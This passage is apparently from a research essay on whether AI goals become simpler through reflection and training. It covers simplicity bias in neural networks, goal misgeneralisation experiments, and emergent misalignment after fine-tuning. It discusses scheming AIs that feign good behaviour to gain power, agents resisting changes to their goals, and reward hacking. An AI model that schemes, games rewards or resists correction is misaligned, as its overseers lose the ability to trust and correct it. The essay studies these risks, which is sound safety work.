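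Consistency does limit how complex preferences can be. An agent with an arbitrary preference between every two of 1,000 outcomes needs 499,500 bits to record them, one for each pair. A consistent ranking of the same outcomes never needs more than about 8,500 bits, because the agent can infer most of the comparisons from the others. But even a random ranking is consistent enough to protect an agent from money pumps, so avoiding them gives the agent no reason to switch to a ranking that is simpler to describe, such as one by number of paperclips.

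Becoming consistent can also make an agent's preferences take longer to describe. Suppose 1,000 outcomes are arranged in a circle, and an agent prefers each one to its neighbour on the right. That rule fits in a sentence, but a trader could keep offering the agent swaps that it would accept, moving it round the circle for ever. Breaking the circle at an arbitrary point produces a consistent ranking, but specifying where the break is takes about ten extra bits.

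### Utilitarians and pluralists

Ngo's main example of reflection simplifying values is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about welfare. They disagree about what welfare is, and Ngo arranges their views by how much they give up for simplicity:

- Objective-list utilitarians count several things as good for a person, such as knowledge and friendship, and have to specify each one.
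- Preference utilitarians count whatever people want. This does away with the list, but it gives a seemingly pointless preference the same standing as a deep one, and the theory still needs a definition of "preference".
- Hedonic utilitarians count only pleasure. The most extreme would fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, whether or not human minds are there to feel it.

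Ngo observes that the last view would amount to squiggle maximisation if people knew which small brain circuits produce happiness. The squiggles would be copies of those circuits.

Philosophers did not reach these views in this order. Jeremy Bentham defended hedonic utilitarianism in the eighteenth century. In 1903 G. E. Moore rejected it for a theory in which personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty are also good in themselves. Preference utilitarianism became prominent later in the twentieth century. Individuals move in both directions. Peter Singer, probably the best-known living utilitarian, gave up preference utilitarianism for hedonic utilitarianism.

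Other philosophers reflected at length and kept many values. In 1930, W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, showing gratitude and not harming others. He held that no general rule ranks them, so people must judge conflicts case by case. Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty and equality are both ultimate values and that no common measure can settle every clash between them. It would be hard to show that Ross and Berlin were less capable than Bentham or that they stopped reflecting too soon.

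Ngo's own account better supports the view that people differ in their taste for simplicity than the view that reflection generally makes values simpler. He writes that people who adopt utilitarianism mostly care far more about simplicity than about preserving their existing values. He also thinks the urge to systematise is strongest in morality and weak elsewhere. For example, people rarely try to derive their tastes in food from a single principle.

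Ngo says that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism is strongly correlated with intelligence, which he finds somewhat worrying. But education and culture could produce such a correlation. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people in twelve groups stories about acts that were disgusting but harmed nobody. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only group in which a majority, 73 per cent, tolerated the most notorious of these acts, and they usually defended it by saying that nobody got hurt. They were just as likely as the others to say that such acts would bother them. Haidt also interviewed working-class adults a few blocks away, who often couldn't see why he was asking for reasons at all. He attributes the students' attitude to their unusual culture. His study didn't compare people by intelligence, so it can't rule out an effect of intelligence, but it shows how much social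 background could explain.

The need to simplify might even weaken as competence increases. One commenter suggested that people simplify their values because they want to reason about them explicitly, and human reasoning with explicit rules is limited. A more capable reasoner could handle longer rules. Ngo similarly argues that human brains have less room and less data than artificial neural networks, so AIs may need simplicity less than people do to reach the same ability.

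Chess expertise gives this some support. The chess master Josh Waitzkin describes how beginners learn a fixed value for each piece, and experts learn that the values depend on everything else on the board. For example, a queen tends to work better with a knight than with a bishop, while a rook works better with a bishop than with a knight. Players later learn principles made up of exceptions to earlier ones. If moral judgement is a similar skill, practice might make it more detailed. The comparison is imperfect, because a chess player's rules are all means to checkmate, and that goal remains simple.

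### Reasons to keep a goal

Ngo's strongest objection to his own argument is that an agent has reason to resist changes to its goals. That reason applies to simplification as much as to any other change, and greater intelligence only makes the agent better at acting on it.

*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why reflection affects goals differently from beliefs. An AI that keeps mispredicting biology experiments has a reason to fix its methods, because better predictions would help it achieve almost any goal. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no comparable reason to change that goal, however strange it looks to humans. When it reflects, it sees that wanting such cheesecakes leads to more of them, which is what it wants.

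A drive towards simplicity would therefore have to be one of the agent's values, and strong enough to override the others. But it can't be the only value that counts, because the simplest values are no values at all, as a commenter on *Value systematization* remarked. In *Coalitional agency*, the third essay in his series, Ngo treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests. They bargain with a higher-level goal of systematising the agent's values, and outside incentives strengthen or weaken bargaining positions without deciding the result. In this view, an agent's values do change, but what they become depends heavily on the goals it started with.

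Bargaining might also stop well before it reaches squiggles. Ngo expects even a superintelligence to have concepts at many scales, so "maximise intelligence" or "maximise power" could be nearly as simple for it as a goal about molecules. These goals would also be much closer to its original values. He thinks "maximise human flourishing" might not be much more complicated.

Thinking on a larger scale doesn't by itself replace an agent's goals. Another commenter imagined an agent that has a perfect model of the world and cares only about two people, Alice and Bob. If it influences world politics, it may aim for a stronger economy for everyone, but only for the sake of Alice and Bob, and it would drop that aim if a stronger economy stopped helping them. Ngo agreed about this agent, but replied that real agents have imperfect models and underspecified values, which gives them a further reason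 to systematise.

### Systems that can modify themselves

An AI that can rewrite itself may be able to protect its goals better than one whose developers keep training it. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes properties that a self-modifying AI would choose to keep, whichever version it has. The complexity of its goals could be one such property. If one AI has a goal that takes 100 bits to describe and another has a goal that takes 10,000, each has reason to build successors that share its own goal. Self-modification would then preserve the difference between them, however capable both became.

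Some simplifications would still appeal to such an AI. Bostrom's point about deleting parts of a utility function that are unlikely to matter also applies if the AI has a value so weak that its other values always outweigh it.

The AI might also delete drives that it no longer needs. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of curiosity, which works as a rough substitute for calculating how useful new information would be. People value curiosity for its own sake, but an AI with a similar impulse and no attachment to it might replace it with the calculation once it could do the calculation well. The AI could also delete kindness. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, warns that an AI might undo its engineers' progress towards humane goals "in an afternoon" if it decided it would rather have other goals. These changes would leave the AI wanting fewer things,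 but it would make them only if its other values favoured them. An AI that was attached to curiosity would keep it.

People can also gain values as they gain experience. Someone might drive to a shop only to buy groceries, grow fond of the route after a hundred trips, and miss it after moving away. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that this happens because human brains don't cleanly separate what people value as a means from what they value for itself. An AI that blurred the two in the same way could gain new objectives with experience, although one that kept them separate would not.

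Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could end up with goals far more complicated than human ones if it kept preferences left over from training or if random details became fixed. Both routes require reflection to leave that detail in place. He thinks a significant fraction of the preferences is much less likely to survive reflection than training is to create them, but he doesn't consider it impossible. Random details can also shape people's values. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their personal philosophy to one thought they had on a particular day when they were about five to seven years old, and who doubt they would have had the same thought later. Such an accident could also remove values, if it led an AI to let one odd preference override all the rest.

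## What the simplicity bias of training implies for goals

An AI can reflect only on goals it already has, and a neural network gets its first goals, if it has any, from training. Experiments show that training tends to produce networks that compute simple functions, where a function is the complete rule from inputs to outputs. Some researchers infer that training will also tend to produce simple goals, but most of the experiments used networks too small to have goals.

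Large networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, so a huge number of functions fit the examples perfectly, and most of them do badly on new cases. Networks can even memorise images with random labels, but when the labels are genuine, stochastic gradient descent usually finds a function that also works on new images. This standard training method repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on one small batch of examples at a time.

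### Why simple functions are common

Many settings of the parameters can give the same function. In a machine with 100 switches, for example, one function might appear whenever the first 20 are in the right positions, regardless of the other 80, while another requires all 100 to be right. Setting the switches at random is then 2^80 (about 10^24) times as likely to produce the first function as the second.

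Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for this effect in a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions were equally likely. All the common ones had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, so a standard compression method can store their 128 outputs in little space. From the trend in the counts, they estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude.

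They connect this pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory. If P(f) is the probability that random parameters give the function f, then

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where K̃(f) is an estimate of the function's description length, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of about a thousand.

The bound holds because an efficient code gives likely functions short labels. A short description of the network is enough to work out how likely each function is and build the code, so any likely function must have a short description too. Carlsmith suspects that this makes the result almost trivial, because the same reasoning seems to apply to any distribution.

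The suspicion is partly right. The bound limits how common complex functions can be, but it doesn't guarantee that any function is common, and Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove a bias exists. In its strict form, the bound also places little constraint on such a small network, because listing a function's 128 outputs takes only 128 bits, and describing the network in an ordinary programming language would probably take more. The counts are better evidence, and Carlsmith also finds them more substantive.

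### Random settings and real training

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether gradient descent finds the same functions as drawing random parameters until some fit the training data. In a typical experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different starting points and counted how often the copies reached each function. They then estimated how often random parameters that fit the same data would give that function. The two probabilities were similar for several kinds of network, on tasks that included handwritten digits and film reviews. The researchers concluded that training's bias comes mainly from the way parameters correspond to functions, and that gradient descent has a secondary effect.

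Later experiments gave conflicting results, and differences in the amount of data seem to explain part of the conflict. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks whose parameters could take only two values. They estimated how accurately a typical random setting that fits all the training images would classify new ones. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, such a setting of their basic network got 28.5 per cent of new images right, whereas gradient descent got 58.7 per cent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. The gap also shrank in most of their other comparisons. So gradient descent adds a useful bias of its own, especially when data are scarce, and counting parameter settings gives only a rough guide to what training will find.

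### How strong the bias has to be

Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the bias itself in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They used a ten-layer network, again with seven yes-or-no inputs, and weakened its preference for simple functions by drawing its initial parameters from a wider range. They trained it on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested it on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test half.

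The strongly biased network did much better than chance when the target function was simple, and it usually learned a function simpler than the target. The weakly biased network usually learned one more complex than the target and made more mistakes. Both did badly on very complex targets.

Even the weakly biased network favoured simple functions heavily. Its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the strongly biased network, each extra bit also roughly halved the probability of any one function, so the two effects cancelled:

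(number of functions of complexity K) × (probability of each) ≈ 2^K × 2^−K = 1, up to a constant.

A random setting of that network's parameters was therefore about equally likely to give a function of any complexity. A network can thus be more likely to produce any particular simple function than any particular complex one, without being more likely to produce a simple function overall. If goals followed the same rule, a particular 20-bit goal would be 2^100 times as likely as a particular 120-bit goal. But there would also be about 2^100 times as many 120-bit goals, so before any training data, the two lengths would be about equally likely.

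The journal's *Peer Review File* records a dispute over how far such results extend. One referee called the network extremely unrealistic and said the title should mention only networks of that size with seven inputs. Mingard and colleagues replied that physicists learn a great deal from simplified models, and added a larger example with 128 inputs that behaved similarly. They also found similar patterns in networks trained on images of digits and everyday objects. This is a good answer for a theory of how networks learn to classify things, but the referee's objection has more force for goals, because a rule that sorts 128 input combinations into two groups doesn't pursue a goal.

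Some networks lack the bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found that the bias in networks with random parameters depends on their components. Rectified linear units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero, gave simple functions at any depth. Units based on sine waves gave much more complex functions as the network got deeper or its parameters larger. In language models, attention, which multiplies internal signals together, tends to make functions more complex, while connections that let signals skip a layer tend to make them simpler. On balance, an untrained copy of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, leaned towards simplicity and produced fairly repetitive text, but changing its units could make its output more or less complex.

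The simplicity bias can also make networks perform worse. In one test, networks had to add several whole numbers and classify whether the sum's remainder after division by a fixed number was small. Networks of rectified linear units learned the easiest version. On harder versions, they could fit every training example but failed on new examples, while some networks with a bias towards complexity succeeded. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies other tasks where the usual bias is not the best. Since engineers choose a network's components, they also influence how strong its simplicity bias is.

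### From simple functions to simple goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives a reason why a bias towards simplicity might produce goals at all. For a task that requires very complicated behaviour, a network could store the right response to each situation, but it might need far less space to store an objective and a general method of searching for actions that achieve it.

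In a later analysis, which Carlsmith examines, Hubinger divides the complexity of such a network into three parts:

complexity ≈ K(world model) + K(search method) + K(goal).

If every candidate network has the same world model and search method, the one with the shortest goal is the simplest overall. Carlsmith uses this to compare four kinds of AI. One pursues the goal its developers specified, another pursues a different goal that also earns full reward in training, and a third seeks reward itself. The fourth is a schemer, which feigns good behaviour to gain power. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so many more goals would fit a schemer than the other three kinds, and training could produce a schemer with a very short goal.

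Carlsmith imagines a network whose concepts are numbered. If the developers' goal is concept 12,634, reward is concept 35,364, and some goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100, then these numbers take 14, 16 and at most 7 bits respectively. The schemer's goal therefore saves at least 7 bits compared with the developers' goal. Carlsmith's upper estimate of the saving is about 50 bits.

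Whether a small difference in simplicity matters depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith prefers the explanation that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other work. If that is the reason, saving 50 parameters would hardly help a network that has a trillion. But if training resembles drawing functions at random, and each extra bit in a function's description halves its probability, the size of the rest of the network is irrelevant. A network that is seven bits simpler than another would be 128 times as likely, and one that is 50 bits simpler would be about a million billion times as likely. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works like this.

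Even on the second view, a short goal helps only if the network as a whole is simpler, and Carlsmith notes that a schemer's extra reasoning may take parameters. If that reasoning added 60 bits and the shorter goal removed 50, the network would be 10 bits more complex overall. Nobody can measure either quantity nearly that precisely, so we can't tell from the three-part sum which kind of AI to expect.

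People usually prefer simple theories because they tend to predict well. Carlsmith also doubts that this reason applies to goals. If training favours simple goals anyway, it resembles someone who denies that there are moral facts but still prefers simple moral principles, out of a habit that works well in science.

### Counting goals

A different argument relies on the number of goals rather than their length. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* gives its general form: if a space contains far more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that many goals would lead a capable system to scheme and only a few would lead it to behave well for its own reasons, so scheming is more likely.

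Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new cases than succeed, yet trained networks usually succeed. They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability. The principle leads to well-known paradoxes because the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. They argue that without the principle there is very little reason to worry about scheming.

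In a published response, Carlsmith accepted that indifference can't be a strict rule but defended a looser use of it. Suppose a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday. It seems reasonable to guess that he had Chinese food. We then learn that he recently played golf, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. We would have guessed wrong about his leisure by counting venues, but it isn't clear that this should change our guess about his dinner. Similarly, learning that training avoids functions that fail on new cases need not tell us much about which goals it produces.

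Carlsmith added that this success could count against scheming if we knew which property training favours and could show that schemers lack it. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but schemers may have simpler goals, so this leads back to the previous argument.

Belrose and Pope are right that a bare count is a poor guide. In the experiment with 128 inputs, we would have predicted from it that the network would do no better than chance. But their example doesn't show that training avoids scheming, because a schemer can do well on new cases as long as good behaviour serves its goal. To use either argument, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each goal, and the experiments measure this only for functions.

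### What the bias acts on

The simplicity bias acts on the whole function from inputs to outputs. A network's goal is at most one part of what determines that function, along with its knowledge, its habits and its method of choosing actions. The experiments don't show that training simplifies each part separately. Training could produce a simple overall function with a more complex goal if that goal made the other parts simpler.

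The usual measures of simplicity aren't designed to detect simple goals. Lempel-Ziv compression, for example, measures how repetitive a sequence is. A perfect chess player's moves follow from a short program, but a list of its best moves in millions of positions would contain few repetitions, so it would score as complex. A player that always advanced its leftmost movable pawn would score as much simpler, although "advance the leftmost pawn" is not obviously a shorter goal than "win". Evidence that networks favour compressible outputs is therefore weak evidence that they favour short goals pursued by clever means.

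A network is also a poor match for the general-purpose computer used to define description length. It runs each layer once per output, in a fixed order, so a short program that loops through thousands of possibilities may have no short equivalent in the parameters. A collection of rules for different situations might take up less of the network than a search method and a single objective. This objection is weaker for a system that produces text step by step, because it can spread a search over many steps, but nobody has shown that search with a simple goal is more compact than a collection of rules.

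Researchers use "simple" for different properties of a network. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) distinguishes networks that rely on simple features of their inputs from networks whose performance hardly changes when their parameters change slightly. The second kind also has a short description in a sense, because its parameters don't need to be precise. But such a network could still pursue a complicated goal.

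Finally, if two goals lead to the same behaviour on every input, they correspond to the same function, so a bias over functions can't favour one over the other. For the bias to favour one, the goals must lead to different behaviour on some input, though that input may never arise in training.

### When data outweigh simplicity

A two-part code shows how a bias towards goals with short descriptions would compete with evidence. It describes data by stating a rule and then listing corrections for the cases the rule gets wrong. The best rule gives the shortest total description, so a longer rule can be better if it needs fewer corrections.

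The numbers in this example are invented. Developers reward an AI for an intended objective that takes 120 bits to describe. A simpler proxy objective, one that usually recommends the same actions, takes 20 bits. In some training episodes the two conflict, and each conflict costs the proxy 5 bits, because the code must record that a different action earned the reward. After n conflicts, the totals are

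proxy: 20 + 5n bits; intended objective: 120 bits.

The totals are equal after 20 conflicts, and any further conflict makes the intended objective the shorter description. Reaching 20 conflicts takes about 2,000 episodes if 1 per cent of episodes contain a conflict, and about 20,000 if 0.1 per cent do. If training contains no conflicts, the proxy remains 100 bits shorter however long training runs.

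Training may also favor a compromise for a while. Suppose a 60-bit objective gets three-quarters of the conflicts right, so its penalty averages 1.25 bits per conflict.

| Conflicts | Episodes, at 1 per cent | Proxy (bits) | Compromise (bits) | Intended objective (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 120 | 85 | 120 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 220 | 110 | 120 |
| 60 | 6,000 | 320 | 135 | 120 |

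The compromise overtakes the proxy after 11 conflicts and stays ahead until the 48th. As evidence builds up, the description of the favoured objective grows from 20 bits to 60 and then to 120, although the preference for short descriptions never weakens.

Mingard and colleagues observed a similar effect in actual networks. They considered only functions that fit the training data perfectly, so a single conflict rules a function out. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability

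(1 − ε)^m.

A proxy that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs has only about a two-in-a-billion chance of fitting 2,000 examples. As Mingard and colleagues enlarged the training set, the complexity of the functions their networks learned clustered more closely around that of the target. More data therefore favours more complex functions only where the target is complex. If a network has a weak simplicity bias and begins with functions more complex than the target, more data moves it towards simpler ones.

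Teney and colleagues trained networks to estimate a value from an image that contained a handwritten digit and a coloured band. In training, the digit and the intensity of the colour both indicated the right value, so the two cues never conflicted. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity relied on the colour, while networks with a moderate bias relied more on the digit. More images of the same kind would not have shown which cue was intended. These networks had no objective in the sense used here, but agents trained in experiments can learn proxies in much the same way.

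The 120-bit figure would be lower for a capable network that already had a concept close to the intended objective. If pointing to that concept takes only 30 bits and the proxy still takes 20, the intended objective is tied with the proxy after two conflicts instead of 20. Better knowledge of the world can therefore make a complicated goal easier to learn, even if training favours short descriptions as strongly as before.

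More data does not guarantee the intended objective, because the code favors whatever fits the recorded rewards. Suppose the people who give the rewards make a predictable mistake in one episode in 200. Each mistake adds 5 bits to the total code length for the intended objective, but adds nothing for a 150-bit objective of doing whatever those people will approve, which is 30 bits longer to begin with. The totals are equal after six mistakes, or about 1,200 episodes, and from then on the code favors the longer, less desirable objective.

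### Larger networks

More capable AI systems usually have larger networks, so if the simplicity bias grew with network size, more competent systems could tend to have simpler goals. Most of the evidence suggests that size alone changes the bias little. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network is large enough to express every function, adding parameters should hardly affect how likely each function is, because that probability depends mainly on the function's complexity. In the switch example, adding 100 switches that do nothing multiplies the number of settings for each function by 2^100, so the ratio between them stays the same.

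Experiments broadly support this. Teney and colleagues found that widening a network had no effect on the complexity of the functions it computes with random weights, but adding layers increased complexity for some types of unit. Mingard and colleagues got similar results from their small network and from a mathematical approximation to an infinitely wide one. They concluded that size is not an important factor in why networks generalise at all, though it can affect how well they generalise.

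There are some exceptions. When Pakman and colleagues roughly doubled the number of parameters in their basic network, the typical accuracy of random settings that fit 30 digits rose from 28.5 to 30.9 per cent. They also report that in one example from another group, the advantage of typical settings disappeared once the network was wide enough. Engineers can also strengthen the bias as they enlarge a network. *SimBa* (2024) describes a network design for agents that learn from rewards. Its normalisation and layer-skipping connections are intended to favour simple functions so that the network can use more parameters.

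Larger networks also tend to get more training data, which may matter more than their size. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reports that the estimated probability of randomly chosen parameters behaving like a given network falls as that network trains. Under the two-part code, training a larger model on more varied data would expose it to more conflicts and could support a longer objective, unless the extra data left out the same conflicts as the original data.

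None of these experiments measures the goals of a large trained model. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that gradient descent adds to the simplicity bias of an untrained network. Those biases could favour shorter goals or longer ones, and we can't tell which by counting random parameter settings.

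## What objectives trained models have learned

Experiments on trained agents come closer than counting parameter settings to showing which goals training produces. Researchers train an agent in situations where pursuing either of two objectives earns the same reward, then test it where the objectives conflict to see which one it pursues.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied neural networks that learned to play simple video games from reward alone. In one game, CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth ten points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but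 usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. One test for distinguishing this from incompetence borrows Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. The behaviour has to fit some goal better than it fits a mechanical rule, while earning little of the intended reward.

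An agent can collect the coin often without having learned to seek it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a scripted player that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent sometimes ended up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind the agent.

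### Whether the proxies were simpler

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier than the intended objective, either because the proxies rely on features that the network's inductive bias favours or because they produce reward more often. CoinRun fits the first explanation, since an agent can move right without being able to recognise a coin.

The results from their other games are less clear. In one maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. "Yellow" and "line" are about equally short in English, so the result shows only that colour was easier for this network to use than shape.

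Another game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent usually collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. An objective that covers both keys and chests is not obviously simpler than one that covers chests alone. The agent more likely learned to collect keys because picking one up had always led towards a reward.

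Even the CoinRun agent had two proxies, one in each of its parts. The actor, which chose moves, had learned to move right, and the critic, which predicted future reward, had learned to value a location. Langosco and colleagues did not measure the length of any of these objectives, and they varied the training levels but not the agent's competence.

### How often the objectives conflict

A few conflicts between possible objectives during training can be enough to change which one an agent pursues. When 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, Langosco and colleagues' agent became much more likely to seek the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them wherever they were. In mazes, by contrast, an agent trained to find cheese near one corner kept heading for the corner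 until the area where the cheese might be was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of conflicts much more finely. They built three small worlds in which a mouse moves around a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner in the first world and on a dish in the second, and the third is a version of the game with keys and chests. The proxy and the intended objective conflicted in between 0.001 and 10 per cent of training levels. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse pursued the proxy in the first and third worlds until about 10 per cent of levels contained a conflict. In the second, it stopped pursuing the proxy at about 1 per cent.

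Under the two-part code, each conflict between the proxy and the intended objective makes the proxy's code longer, so even rare conflicts should eventually favour the intended objective. But in the experiment, much longer training made the mouse only slightly more likely to learn the intended objective in the world with the dish.

A theorem in the same work helps to explain why the share matters. Suppose the best possible score is 1, a fraction α of levels contain a conflict, and an agent that pursues the proxy loses the whole reward in each of those levels. Its average loss is then α. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best score, it can stop at the proxy whenever

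α ≤ ε.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this shows only that the outcome is possible. How likely it is depends on the inductive bias, which they leave out.

The inequality also suggests one way competence could matter. If the proxy conflicts with the intended objective in 1 per cent of levels, an agent scoring within 0.05 of the best could be pursuing the proxy in every level, but an agent scoring within 0.005 could not. Better training performance therefore limits how far an agent can be pursuing a simple proxy, provided that training includes some conflicts.

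Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice on those levels. In the first world, every version of this method produced a mouse that sought the cheese when 1 per cent of the original levels contained a conflict. The strongest version worked in all three worlds even when only one in 100,000 levels contained a conflict. This version had an unrealistic advantage because a separate program calculated the best possible score for each level. When the same method had to estimate that score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

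The same kind of network could learn either objective, depending on which levels it trained on. It could also learn something in between. Some mice reached the cheese in part of the maze but not elsewhere, and that part grew as conflicts became more common or the training method improved. An objective such as "go to the cheese if it is in this region, and otherwise to the corner" may well take longer to describe than either objective alone.

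*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a version of the experiment in which language models from several families were trained on questions whose correct answer was always labelled A. The models learned to choose by position, and their behaviour also shifted on kinds of data that were not in the training set. Every training example was factually correct, so errors in the data cannot be the cause. A preference for short rules would predict this result, since "choose A" is about as short as a rule can be. But "choose A" also got every training question right with the least work, and further training on unbiased questions reversed the shift, though unevenly.

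### From insecure code to general misbehaviour

In these experiments the researchers knew in advance which two objectives they were comparing. A discovery in 2025 raised the same problem in a less controlled form. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jan Betley and colleagues found by accident that language models fine-tuned, or trained further, on insecure computer code could give harmful answers to a broad range of questions unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment.

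*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters by fine-tuning them on new sets of harmful examples, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. A single rank-1 adapter, the smallest form of a common add-on for fine-tuning, was enough. Other researchers have since used the same kinds of examples.

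A model trained on bad medical advice can fit the data in at least two ways. It can give harmful advice on everything, or give harmful advice about medicine but behave well otherwise. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared general and narrow solutions of this kind and argued that the general one is easier to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that they compared the solutions' efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient solution fits the training data with a small change to the network, and a stable one still fits after a slight disturbance.

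A small change to a network does not necessarily have a short description. Nudging a million parameters by tiny random amounts takes millions of bits to describe, while doubling every parameter is an enormous change that takes only a few words. Stability is closer to simplicity, but a stable network can still pursue a complicated goal.

A better argument that the general rule is simpler, at least for these models, is that a model that has read a great deal of human writing presumably already has a concept of a malicious speaker. Fine-tuning can produce the general rule by switching the model to that concept, whereas the narrow rule also needs a boundary around medicine. The general rule is then shorter given what the model knows, so this is a claim about K(U|W), not K(U).

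If so, changing what a model learns before fine-tuning should change how far the misbehaviour spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this in an artificial world with eight subject areas and twelve tasks, each with an approved and an unapproved version. The researchers varied how much of the early training data used the unapproved versions, from 32.5 to 100 per cent, and then trained every model on the approved ones. Later, they taught the models the unapproved version of one task in one area. When that task was hard, the ratio of unapproved behaviour in other areas to that in the taught area rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37 as the unapproved share of the early data increased. When the task was easy, the early data made little difference.

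In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions by fine-tuning one language model on one set of risky financial advice with 29 different schedules for the learning rate (the size of each training step). No schedule fitted the training data equally well while leaving the model better behaved in general. This supports the claim that narrow solutions are hard to find, but all the runs might have reached much the same solution, and a different method might find a narrow one.

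Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the spread of misbehavior isn't entirely due to a learned rule about harm. They fine-tuned models on either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated chemistry answers from a public question site. Both sets made the models misbehave more broadly, although the low-rated answers had a larger effect. Good chemistry answers can hardly teach a model to be malicious. The fine-tuning may instead have undone some of the models' earlier safety training, which would require no new objective.

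### Limits of the general solution

Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model was harmful less consistently than we might expect if fine-tuning had given it the single objective of being harmful. They collected 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the original model's internal representation of it and the average representation of the fine-tuning examples. They then fine-tuned the model and had another AI score its answers for harm.

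Harm fell as distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and training data (−1 would mean that greater distance always went with less harm). The original models showed almost no correlation (−0.07). The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the pattern because it comes from whichever layer of each network gave the best result, though many other layers showed the same trend. With the advice data, but not with insecure code, open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training examples, which could explain part of the pattern.

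The form of the examples also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The code versions produced less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5 per cent. A model that had simply learned "be harmful" from the content should have been less sensitive to its format.

Li and colleagues also looked for a shared cause inside the models. Earlier researchers had compared a model's internal activity during harmful and harmless answers, and found that the difference pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the training data. Li and colleagues confirmed this for similar kinds of data. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. But the directions for medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04.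 Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3 per cent.

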